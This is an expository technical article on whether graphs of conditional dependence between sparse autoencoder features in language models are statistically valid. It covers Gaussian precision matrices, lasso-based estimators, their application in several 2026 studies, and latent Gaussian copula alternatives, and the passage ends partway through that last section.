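# When conditional-independence graphs over sparse autoencoder features are statistically valid

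## Sparse autoencoder features and what an edge between them claims

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token. The individual coordinates of this vector seldom mean anything a person could name, so interpretability researchers often rewrite it in other terms. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a shallow network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. A feature's activation on a token is the non-negative amount of its direction in the sum, which is zero for nearly all tokens. Many features respond to recognisable things, such as possessive pronouns or legal language.

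After finding features, researchers want to know how they relate. A large dictionary contains near-duplicates and groups of narrow features that together cover one broad concept, and a graph over the features might reveal that structure. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 conference paper, builds such graphs and finds them sparse, stable under resampling and poorly explained by raw correlations. An edge is meant to mark a direct link between two features, one that no other feature in the dictionary can account for. The usual method for finding these edges comes from the statistics of Gaussian (bell-curve) data, but feature activations are far from Gaussian.

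### How an SAE produces its zeros

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of an SAE, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f(x)$ is the list of feature activations, which is much longer than $x$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary directions. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of $f(x)$ at zero. Each feature's pre-activation is its entry in $W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$, which can be any real number. Applying $\sigma$ to the pre-activations produces the zeros, and SAE designs differ mainly in their choice of $\sigma$.

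The oldest choice of activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training then adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the ReLU lets false positives through, because a feature's pre-activation is low but not always below zero when its concept is absent. Lowering the bias $b_{enc}$ removes these false positives but also understates the feature where it is present. Their JumpReLU gives each feature $i$ a learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. A pre-activation above $\theta_i$ passes unchanged and anything below becomes zero, so a JumpReLU activation never takes a value between zero and its threshold.

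In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets all the others to zero (their code also applies a ReLU, in case one of the $k$ is negative). Whether a feature fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, therefore depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own, so TopK itself creates some dependence between features. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, which lets the number of active features vary by token. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Features compete in this way only during training. Afterwards, one fixed threshold applies to all features, estimated by averaging the smallest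 positive activation over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes out the resulting rule, which is to apply a ReLU and then keep the value if it exceeds the threshold. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a token's activations then no longer depend on what else is in the batch.

Gemma Scope is an open collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, have $2^{17}$ features each, or about 131,000. That makes about 8.6 billion pairs of features per SAE, each a possible edge. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a graph over one of these SAEs, at layer 10, and reports that about 134 features fire on an average token. An average feature therefore fires on roughly one token in a thousand, and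 two unrelated features with that rate would fire together about once in a million tokens. Rates vary a lot, though. In SAEs of the same width on a smaller Gemma model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of features fire on over a tenth of all tokens.

### Conditional independence

Suppose a feature C fires on 1% of tokens, all of them in legal text. Features A and B mark two unrelated mannerisms of legal prose. They fire only where C fires, each on half of C's tokens, as if by separate coin flips. Over the whole corpus A and B each fire on 0.5% of tokens and fire together on 0.25%, a hundred times more often than chance would produce, and their correlation is about 0.5. Yet within C's tokens, learning that A fired doesn't improve a guess about B at all, and outside them neither ever fires. A and B are conditionally independent given C:

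$$P(A, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C).$$

The conditional-independence graph extends this to any number of variables. Two variables have an edge unless they are independent given all the others. For the three features above, the graph is the chain A–C–B. A and B have no edge despite being substantially correlated, which is normal. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) notes that a sparse graph is compatible with dense correlations because dependence travels along its paths. If a method drew an edge between A and B here, it would be an indirect edge, the kind of mistake these graphs are meant to avoid.

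"Given all the others" covers only the variables in the dataset. If the SAE had never learned C, an edge between A and B would be correct, and no statistical method could distinguish it from a direct link. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, analyze the extreme case for Gaussian data, in which one unobserved variable drives all the observed ones. The graph over the observed variables then has an edge between every pair.

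Duplicate features cause the opposite problem. If A has an exact copy, A′, then knowing A′ fully determines A, so A is independent of C given the rest. The same is true of A′ given A. Neither has an edge to C, although C is what makes them fire. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) states that independence can safely be read off whole paths, and not just single missing edges, when the factors of the joint density are positive everywhere. A dictionary with duplicated features, or with features that fire only when some other feature does, has no such guarantee.

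### The Gaussian theorem and where it uses normality

Testing independence given 131,000 other variables looks hopeless. For Gaussian data it reduces to inverting a matrix. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the variables and $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$ for its inverse, the precision matrix. If the variables are jointly Gaussian and $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

$$\Theta_{ij} = 0 \iff X_i \text{ and } X_j \text{ are independent given all the other variables.}$$

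Waldorp and Marsman give a three-variable example. The first variable has variance 2 and a covariance of −1 with each of the other two. Those two each have variance 1.5, and their covariance is 0.5, so their correlation is 1/3. Inverting this covariance matrix gives ones on the diagonal, $\Theta_{12} = \Theta_{13} = 0.5$, and $\Theta_{23} = 0$. The first variable therefore explains all of the correlation between the second and the third, and the graph has no edge between them.

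The precision matrix also yields the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after removing from each its best linear prediction from all the others:

$$\rho_{ij \mid \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}.$$

This formula holds for any variables whose covariance matrix has an inverse, whatever their distribution, so a zero in $\Theta$ always means a zero partial correlation. The next step, from zero partial correlation to conditional independence, uses normality. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Gaussian assumption there. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean zero is, up to a constant, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\Theta_{ij}x_ix_j$. When $\Theta_{ij} = 0$, no term in the sum contains both $x_i$ and $x_j$, so the density splits into one factor without $x_i$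 and another without $x_j$. This makes $x_i$ and $x_j$ independent given the other variables. In a non-Gaussian density, other terms can make them conditionally dependent even when $\Theta_{ij} = 0$.

When variables are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of one from the others is linear, and uncorrelated residuals are also independent. Feature activations need not have either property. In the legal-text example, the partial correlation between A and B is exactly zero, correctly reflecting their independence given C, because C is an on/off variable and any prediction from an on/off variable is linear. If the chance of A firing depended nonlinearly on C's magnitude (the size of its activation when it fires), the partial correlation could be non-zero even if A and B were still independent given C.

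### Two ways to estimate the graph

The graphical lasso estimates the whole precision matrix at once. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, supplied a fast algorithm for it, which solved problems with 1,000 variables in about a minute. From the sample covariance matrix $S$ it finds the $\Theta$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Theta - \mathrm{tr}(S\Theta) - \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_1.$$

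The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood. The last is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\Theta$, which pushes weak entries to exactly zero. Some such penalty is needed when there are fewer tokens than features, because $S$ then has no inverse. The data enter only through $S$, so two datasets with the same covariances give the same graph even if they differ in other ways. Shrivastava and Chajewska (2022), in *Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs*, call the estimator sensible even for non-Gaussian data, since the objective still measures a kind of distance between matrices. That is a fair defence of it as an estimate of $\Theta$, but it doesn't show that a zero in $\Theta$ means conditional independence. They also use "conditional independence graph" for any graph whose edge weights are partial correlations, which makes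 this distinction easy to miss.

Nodewise regression builds the graph one variable at a time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, predict each variable $a$ from all the others by choosing the coefficients $\theta$, with $\theta_a = 0$, that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert X_a - X\theta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ holds $n$ observations of every variable and $X_a$ is the column for $a$. The predictors with non-zero coefficients become $a$'s neighbours. This works because, in the population, the coefficient of $b$ in the best linear prediction of $a$ is $-\Theta_{ab}/\Theta_{aa}$, which vanishes exactly where the precision matrix does. The regressions for $a$ and for $b$ can disagree in a finite sample, so one either keeps an edge only if both find it or accepts it if either does. The penalty $\lambda$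 needs care. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove, for a simple example, that the value giving the best predictions selects the wrong neighbourhood with probability approaching one, because it lets in noise variables. The LessWrong post uses this method, after a first pass that discards weakly correlated pairs, and keeps only the edges that both regressions find. Its author warns that the result is no true precision graph, because SAE activations are not Gaussian.

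### Four graphs on the same data

Once the Gaussian assumption goes, "the graph over the features" could mean several things.

| Graph | What a missing edge between two features means |
|---|---|
| Linear graph | Their activations have zero partial correlation. |
| Latent graph | The hidden Gaussian variables assumed to lie behind their activations are independent given the other hidden variables. |
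| Firing graph | Whether one fires is independent of whether the other fires, given which other features fire. |
| Activation graph | Their activations, zeros and magnitudes together, are independent given all the other activations. |

With Gaussian activations the linear, latent and activation graphs would coincide, and the firing graph would have no use, since nothing would ever be exactly zero. With real activations the graphs come apart, and a small calculation shows how easily. Take three hidden Gaussian variables in a chain A–C–B. The end variables each correlate with C at $1/\sqrt{2}$ and with each other at 1/2. The product of the two outer correlations is also 1/2, so the partial correlation of A and B is zero and the latent graph has no edge between them. Now let each feature fire when its hidden variable is above its mean. The correlations between the on/off indicators come out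 at 1/2 for the pairs with C and 1/3 for A with B, and the partial correlation of A and B becomes

$$\frac{1/3 - 1/4}{1 - 1/4} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

The firing graph has an A–B edge. C's indicator keeps only one bit of the hidden variable, and the part it throws away still links the other two. (Real features fire far less often than half the time, which changes the numbers and leaves the mechanism in place.)

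The firing and activation graphs can each contain an edge that the other lacks. Two features might fire independently but have magnitudes that rise and fall together when both are on, which gives an edge only in the activation graph. Or both might depend on the magnitude of a third feature. Conditioning on that magnitude makes the two independent, but conditioning only on whether the third feature fired leaves them dependent, so the edge appears only in the firing graph.

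### What validity requires

A feature graph is statistically valid when the method estimates the graph the researcher claims, converges to that graph as the number of tokens grows, and controls the rate of false edges. Each condition can fail separately. For example, a researcher who computes partial correlations but reports conditional independence has estimated a different graph from the one claimed, and more data will make that estimate more precise without correcting the mismatch.

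Convergence requires further conditions, even for Gaussian data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's result requires neighbourhoods that are small relative to the sample and partial correlations that are not too close to zero. It also requires neighbourhood stability, a limit on how well $a$'s true neighbours can jointly predict a variable that is not a neighbour. To check this, one regresses the non-neighbour on those neighbours, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the same neighbour's coefficient in predicting $a$, and adds up the results. The sum must stay below one in absolute value. If its absolute value exceeds one, the probability that the estimated neighbourhood has no false members goes to zero as the sample grows.

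A test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would draw about 8.6 million edges among 131,000 features that had no links at all. Mateos and colleagues describe the common remedy of controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false edges among those reported. They caution that the standard procedure's guarantee assumes independent tests, and tests on the edges of one graph are rarely independent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer a weaker finite-sample guarantee, which bounds only the probability of joining two parts of the graph that have no true connection. Within a connected part, the chance of a false edge depends on the unknown covariance matrix, and they found no way to bound it.

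Researchers have four ways to handle the mismatch between Gaussian tools and activations that are mostly zero. Three of them were developed largely for data from genomics, the microbiome and neural recordings. The first is to keep the linear graph and interpret its edges only as partial correlations. The second is to assume that a hidden Gaussian vector underlies the zeros and estimate its precision matrix. The third is to discard the magnitudes and model only which features fire, typically with an Ising model, a distribution over on/off variables with one term per variable and one coupling per pair. The fourth is to model firing and magnitude together with a hurdle model, which gives zero its own probability and uses a separate continuous distribution for the non-zero values.

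## The case for keeping linear partial-correlation graphs

The simplest response to the mismatch is to keep the Gaussian tools but treat each edge only as a fact about linear prediction. At least three works from 2026 use sparse linear regression in this way to draw graphs over SAE features.

### What a partial correlation measures in any data

For any variables whose covariance matrix has an inverse, a partial correlation has a fixed meaning in terms of prediction error. Take the best linear prediction of feature $a$ from all the other features, and the best one from all of them except $b$. The mean squared errors (MSE) of the two predictions satisfy

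$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(a \mid \text{all others})}{\mathrm{MSE}(a \mid \text{all others except } b)} = 1 - \rho_{ab\mid\text{rest}}^2 .$$

With a partial correlation of 0.3, adding $b$ removes 9% of the remaining error. With a partial correlation of zero, it removes none.

Linear prediction is also arguably the right thing to measure when the aim is to find redundant SAE features, whatever the distribution of their activations. Suppose the best linear prediction of feature $a$'s activation is a constant plus $\sum_b \beta_b f_b$, where $f_b$ is the activation of another feature $b$. One could then delete $a$ from the dictionary, add $\beta_b$ times $a$'s direction to the direction of each other feature $b$, and add the constant times $a$'s direction to the decoder's bias. If $a$'s direction has length one, the mean squared change in the reconstruction is exactly $1/\Theta_{aa}$, the mean squared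 error of the prediction. A strong but nonlinear relationship would not permit this substitution, because the decoder only adds up feature directions scaled by their activations.

Partial correlations also remove many indirect links. Suppose the legal-text feature C, which fires on 1% of tokens, has twenty narrow features instead of two, each firing on half of C's tokens by its own coin flip. Any two of the twenty have a correlation of about 0.5, so a graph of raw correlations would contain 190 edges among them, besides the 20 edges to C. The linear graph keeps only those 20, but they are weaker. Each narrow feature has a correlation of 0.71 with C but a partial correlation of only 0.22, because the other nineteen already predict most of C's firing.

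Adjustment can help even when it doesn't reduce a correlation to zero. In the chain of thresholded Gaussian variables, it reduced the correlation between the two end features from 1/3 to 1/9, and a researcher who ignores weak edges would probably discard the edge between them.

Some evidence suggests that considering candidate neighbours together works better on real features than considering them in pairs. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) build directed graphs in which broad features are the parents of narrower ones. They warn that co-occurrence, redundancy and indirect ancestry can produce spurious links in graphs assembled pair by pair. Their method instead scores each candidate set of parents as a whole, by how closely the parents' summed contributions to the reconstruction match the child's. On a fixed dictionary, switching from separately chosen edges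 to whole sets raised the share of multi-parent relations that held up on unseen activations from 35% to 66%. They didn't test nodewise regression, and their graphs represent hierarchy rather than conditional independence. But the lasso also fits all its candidates jointly, so it tends to give a coefficient of zero to a candidate that only repeats what another contributes.

### Scaling to 131,000 features

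A precision matrix for 131,000 features has about 17 billion entries, or some 69 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the graphical lasso has to update such a matrix repeatedly. Nodewise regression splits the problem into 131,000 separate regressions that can run in parallel. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended it partly because it requires little computation. Each regression still has 131,000 possible predictors, though, and *Innovated Scalable Efficient Estimation in Ultra-Large Gaussian Graphical Models* (2016) cautions that nodewise methods may become inefficient when the number of variables is huge.

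Screening lets the method run with little compute at this scale. *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) estimates each variable's neighbours by thresholding its sample correlations with the others. The feature graphs use screening more conservatively, as a first pass that leaves each regression with a short list of candidate neighbours.

A correlation screen can miss pairs of features with a strong partial correlation. Suppose that A and B are independent and that C's activation is roughly their sum. A and B have zero correlation, so the screen would discard the pair before any regression. But for a given value of C, a higher A means a lower B, so their partial correlation is strongly negative.

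The LessWrong study of March 2026 combines these pieces. Its author ran random sequences from FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, through Gemma 2 27B and sampled the activations of the 131,000-feature SAE at layer 10. The first step computes the correlation $r$ between features and converts it to a Fisher z-score,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which for Gaussian data has a nearly normal sampling error of known size. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate, then determines which correlations count as significant, and only the strongest candidates for each feature go forward. Next, a lasso regression predicts the feature from its candidates, with a sweep over values of the penalty. An edge enters the graph only if each of the two features selects the other.

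The author repeated the procedure on 30 random resamples, pairing each with a null run made by shuffling every feature's activations separately. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but removes any dependence between features. The comparison therefore tests for dependence of any kind and can't distinguish direct from indirect dependence.

### Edges that recur

The counts from the 30 resamples and their null runs are cumulative, so an edge found in five resamples also counts in the rows above.

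| Resamples containing the edge | Edges found | Edges expected under the null | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Edges that appear only once are almost uninformative, since shuffled data produce nearly as many of them as real data. Requiring two appearances brings the estimated false discovery rate well below the author's 10% limit and leaves a graph of 57,047 edges. This graph has fewer than one edge per feature and connects about one in 150,000 of the possible pairs.

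This stability criterion is also lenient. An edge can enter this graph by appearing in two of the 30 resamples, and only about one in 190 of the retained edges appears in all 30. The author used a single shuffle per resample and calls the experiment preliminary.

The author inspected by hand only the 302 edges that appear every time, which join 227 features. They form one large component of 98 features, a handful of smaller ones and a great many tiny ones. The tiny components appear to be mostly duplicated features whose dictionary directions are nearly parallel, which is the redundancy that linear prediction ought to find. The smaller standalone components are easy to recognise:

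- nine features for possessive pronouns and some of their contexts
- nine for forms of "to be" with descriptive context
- seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb
- five for "has been"
- five for negations such as "not" and "didn't"

The large component is less tidy. The author split it into communities, including one for proper names and place names and another for apostrophes, dates and legal citations. Many communities have a member that doesn't fit the theme, and two are catch-alls for technical jargon, legal language and code. Across the graph, edge strength is only weakly related to the cosine similarity between the two features' directions, so the edges don't just reflect which features have similar directions.

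The coherent groups are good evidence that the edges track something about language, but weaker evidence that the edges are direct, because features for different possessive pronouns would probably also cluster in a graph of raw correlations. The author says that this is not a true precision graph and that the first pass depends on correlations, and presents the result as a sparser refinement of the correlation structure. In the post, "stable" means only stable under resampling from one dataset.

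Zachary Maas extended the same kind of estimator in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper for the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026. It keeps the nodewise lasso and the calibration against null resamples, but bases the initial screening on each feature's support, the set of tokens on which it fires. This is sensible for activations that are almost always zero, because a few very large values can dominate a correlation. The regression that follows is still linear, so the edges keep their meaning.

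Maas also used a second corpus besides FineWeb: WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. He found some organisation common to both corpora and some specific to each. This partly answers the worry about relying on one dataset. It also shows that each graph describes a dictionary together with a corpus, and the paper accordingly calls its graphs "dataset-conditioned". Many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings, and neither raw correlations nor the similarity of decoder directions explains the graphs well. The case for linear graphs depends on this result, because the regression would have added nothing if the edges had merely copied the strongest correlations. The result doesn't establish that the regression removed the right edges, since a graph with many random errors would also fit the correlations badly.

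### Predicting one layer from another

Both of those graphs stay within one layer. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use sparse regression to connect layers. They want circuits, which are small subgraphs of a model's components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by intervention, replacing a component's activation with one from another input and measuring the effect on the output, or by approximating that effect with gradients. Either way, the cost grows with the size of the language model. Their method, CircuitLasso, needs only recorded activations. If $Z_i$ holds the feature activations at an earlier layer and $Z_j$ those at a later one, it solves

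$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A}\ \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. A non-zero entry of $\hat{A}_{i,j}$ is an edge from an earlier feature to a later one.

The order of computation gives each edge a direction, which can't be determined from partial correlations alone in a within-layer graph. It also changes what each edge is conditional on, because CircuitLasso adjusts for the other features in the earlier layer but not for those in the later one. If two independent early features both feed a later feature, a linear graph over all three joins the early pair, as in the sum example above. CircuitLasso never draws that edge, since it doesn't regress features on others in the same layer. Its edges still describe linear prediction, but they are not edges of the linear graph over both layers.

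Yin and colleagues know that a transformer isn't linear, and they defend the linear model as a surrogate. They want the "dependency skeleton", the list of which components influence which others. They use the coefficients to rank edges and warn against reading them as the sizes of causal effects. They don't rely on the theorems under which a linear causal model recovers true causes. Those theorems require every common cause to be in the data and the errors to behave like independent noise. A language model's activations are deterministic given the input, so the residuals here are only the error of the linear approximation.

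Their main argument is that a real dependence in the nonlinear computation will "generically" give a non-zero linear coefficient, meaning that only a coincidence would make that coefficient exactly zero. They add that variable selection with the lasso is robust to moderate errors in the model's form, and that a nonlinear version of the method finds essentially the same skeleton. They also expect the penalty to remove weak dependencies, whether these come from omitted causes or from small real effects.

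The argument about generic coefficients is a good reason to expect few missed edges, at least with plenty of data, but it gives no protection against false edges. When relationships are curved or the regression omits an important cause, a feature with no direct influence will also generically receive a non-zero coefficient. The penalty removes small coefficients, but a strong omitted cause can produce large ones. Omitted causes arise easily in transformers because the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) carries forward information that the recorded features may not capture.

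### How well the linear surrogate does

CircuitLasso is the only one of the three methods that has been tested against known circuits. Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known by construction. They used the 16 main synthetic cases and one realistic task, indirect object identification, in which a model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based approximation to intervention, and with a refined version called EAP-ig. The structural Hamming distance is the total number of false and missed edges, so lower is better.

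| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | False edges per synthetic case | Missed edges per synthetic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 0.85 | 2.23 |

The linear method is about as accurate as the better intervention-based method and takes a third of the time. On the 16 synthetic cases, it matches EAP-ig exactly in 11 and draws false edges in only two. This is encouraging, because the main argument for the method is that it removes indirect links.

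However, the circuits are tiny. The synthetic cases have 3.3 true edges on average, so a method that drew no edges would average 3.3 errors, against 2.3 for CircuitLasso. On average, CircuitLasso recovers 40% of a case's true edges, and in four of the cases it finds none. The averages also imply about 16 errors on the realistic task for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for plain EAP. Matching interventions is still a meaningful result, but the intervention methods are not very accurate on this benchmark.

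The nonlinear variant, which replaces the linear terms with kernel functions or small neural networks, has the lowest mean distance, 2.84, but takes 3.7 times as long as the linear version. Yin and colleagues conclude that the extra flexibility has diminishing returns. That may well be right for InterpBench, but its true circuits connect model components, such as attention heads and the blocks between them, rather than SAE features. The benchmark therefore can't show how well either version handles variables that are zero on nearly every token, which is where one would most expect a straight line to fit badly.

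SAE features have no known correct answer to check against, so Yin and colleagues used a case study and ablation tests. They ran GPT-2 small on the 8,551 training sentences of CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and averaged each of the 32,768 features per layer over the tokens of each sentence. They used one regression to predict the label from the last layer's features and others to trace the important features back through earlier layers. The label was hard to predict. The classifier reached 72.8% accuracy on test sentences at the best penalty, and still reached 69.1% with a penalty strong enough to set almost all coefficients to zero.

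In the node-ablation test, Yin and colleagues removed features from the language model itself and measured the change in its preference for "grammatical" over "ungrammatical". Their circuits did about as well as those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention, so linear regression can pick out features that affect the model's output. The edge-ablation test was weaker because it didn't involve the language model. They set an edge's coefficient to zero in the linear surrogate and recomputed the surrogate's prediction. A few edges governed that prediction, which is informative about the fitted regression but can't confirm that the language model uses those connections.

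Some of the edges are plausible. A "-self" feature persists from layer 8 to layer 12, and a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 9 leads to one for "ate/eat" in layer 10. Yin and colleagues call the edge from "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 to "-self" in layer 12 spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appear in the same sentence in the data.

Averaging over tokens makes such an edge easy to produce. In one of the paper's example sentences, "He said that himself was hungry," the "-self" feature fires only on "himself", with an activation of 1.35, which becomes 0.17 when averaged over the sentence's eight tokens. A hunger feature that fires on "hungry" is averaged into the same row of data, so the two features rise together in the regression. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect its activations at the earlier word "himself". In that sentence,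 at least, the edge can't describe an influence inside the model.

Linear coefficients have also been useful without any claim about edges. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They ranked the SAE features by their linear coefficients, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier. SHIFT reached 77.1% before retraining and 96.0% after. The linear method took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the manual work. The task only required ranking features by how well they predict a label, which a linear model could do.

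### What the position concedes

Keeping the linear graph means giving up the claim of conditional independence that made these graphs attractive. A missing edge between two features means only that the second does not improve linear prediction of the first once the remaining features are included. The second might still change the spread of the first's activations, or matter only when some third feature is on.

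The linear graph also depends on the scale used to record activations. Replacing every activation with its square root loses no information, so conditional independence doesn't change. The best linear predictions do change, so edges may appear or disappear. There is a reason to prefer raw activations when studying what the decoder adds up, but no obvious reason to prefer any particular scale when studying relationships between concepts.

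The published graphs are even further from the population quantity. A screened regression adjusts only for the candidates that passed the screen, so if the screen drops the feature that explains a correlation, the indirect edge reappears. The lasso then removes small coefficients that may be real, and a rule such as "at least two of 30 resamples" determines which of the remaining edges are kept. An accurate caption for the LessWrong graph would be something like "pairs of features that repeatedly helped to predict each other linearly, given the other screened candidates, on FineWeb".

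Each alternative to a linear partial-correlation graph has to assume a particular form for the distribution of zeros and magnitudes before it can support a claim about independence. If that form is wrong, the claim may be wrong too. A partial correlation measures the linear association between two features, after linear adjustment for the others, without any such assumption. That may be enough for finding near-duplicates or choosing which pairs of features to test by intervention.

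## The case for a hidden Gaussian behind the zeros

Another response to the mismatch is to apply the Gaussian theorem to hidden variables instead of the activations themselves. This approach assumes that each activation is a distorted reading of a hidden Gaussian variable, and that a zero means only that the hidden variable was too low to register. The theorem then holds for the hidden variables, and the task is to estimate their precision matrix from activations that conceal most of their values. Microbiome researchers have used this idea the most, because a zero count in their data often means that sequencing missed a species that was present.

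### Hidden correlations from ranks

The approach began with continuous data. *The Nonparanormal* (Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman, 2009) assumes that each variable $X_j$ has a strictly increasing function $f_j$ such that $f_1(X_1), \dots, f_p(X_p)$ are jointly Gaussian. This is also called a Gaussian copula model. The functions can rescale each variable separately, but all dependence between variables must come from a single correlation matrix $\Sigma$. Because each $f_j$ is invertible, $X_j$ and $f_j(X_j)$ carry the same information, so the observed variables have the same conditional-independence graph as the hidden Gaussian ones. A zero in $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore means that the two corresponding variables are conditionally independent given the rest, even when the observed data are far from Gaussian.

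One can estimate $\Sigma$ without working out the functions, by using only ranks. Take two tokens and check whether the one with the higher activation of feature $j$ also has the higher activation of feature $k$. Agreement scores +1, disagreement −1, and a tie on either feature 0. Kendall's tau is the average score over all pairs of tokens:

$$\hat\tau_{jk} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<i'} \mathrm{sign}(x_{ij}-x_{i'j})\,\mathrm{sign}(x_{ik}-x_{i'k}).$$

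An increasing function preserves order, so the observed and hidden variables have the same tau. For continuous variables with hidden correlation $r$, tau equals $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so a tau of 1/3 implies a hidden correlation of 0.5. Using ranks also removes the linear graph's dependence on scale, because taking square roots of the activations doesn't change their order. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2012) proves that the rank-based method recovers graphs at the optimal rate, and recommends it as a safe replacement for Gaussian methods even when the data are Gaussian.

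### Adding a cut-off

Feature activations violate this model, because no increasing function can turn a variable that is zero on 99.9% of tokens into a bell curve. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data* (2014) extended it to on/off variables, each of which is on when its hidden counterpart exceeds a threshold. Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, then added the version for data with many zeros, the truncated Gaussian copula:

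$$X_j = \begin{cases} U_j & \text{if } U_j > C_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the $U_j$ follow the continuous copula model and $C_j$ is a positive cut-off.

If $U_j$ is a feature's pre-activation and $C_j$ its learned threshold $\theta_j$, this is exactly the JumpReLU rule. A plain ReLU follows the same rule with a cut-off of zero. The hidden variable is less speculative here than in biology, since the encoder computes it. But the match does not establish whether pre-activations follow a Gaussian copula or whether an SAE's zero is a concealed low value. Nor does it explain how 131,000 pre-activations computed from a much shorter vector could have an invertible covariance matrix.

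### From the share of zeros to a graph

The estimator has five steps.

1. For each feature, compute the cut-off on the Gaussian scale as $\hat\Delta_j = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of zeros})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.
2. Compute Kendall's tau for every pair of features.
3. Convert each tau into a hidden correlation with a bridge function, which gives the tau that a hidden correlation $r$ would produce at the two cut-offs.
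4. Repair the resulting matrix if it is not positive definite, meaning that no set of variables could have those correlations.
5. Estimate a sparse precision matrix from the repaired matrix, with the graphical lasso or nodewise regression.

For two truncated variables, Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova derived the bridge function

$$F(r) = 2\,\Phi_4(-\Delta_j, -\Delta_k, 0, 0;\, \Sigma_b) - 2\,\Phi_4(-\Delta_j, -\Delta_k, 0, 0;\, \Sigma_a).$$

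Here $\Phi_4$ is the probability that four Gaussian variables all fall below the listed limits, and $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ are correlation matrices whose entries depend only on $r$. Two of the four conditions are about whether the features exceed their cut-offs, and the other two are about which token has the higher value. The function that gives tau from $r$ has no simple inverse, but it always increases with $r$, so a computer can search for the one value of $r$ that matches the observed tau.

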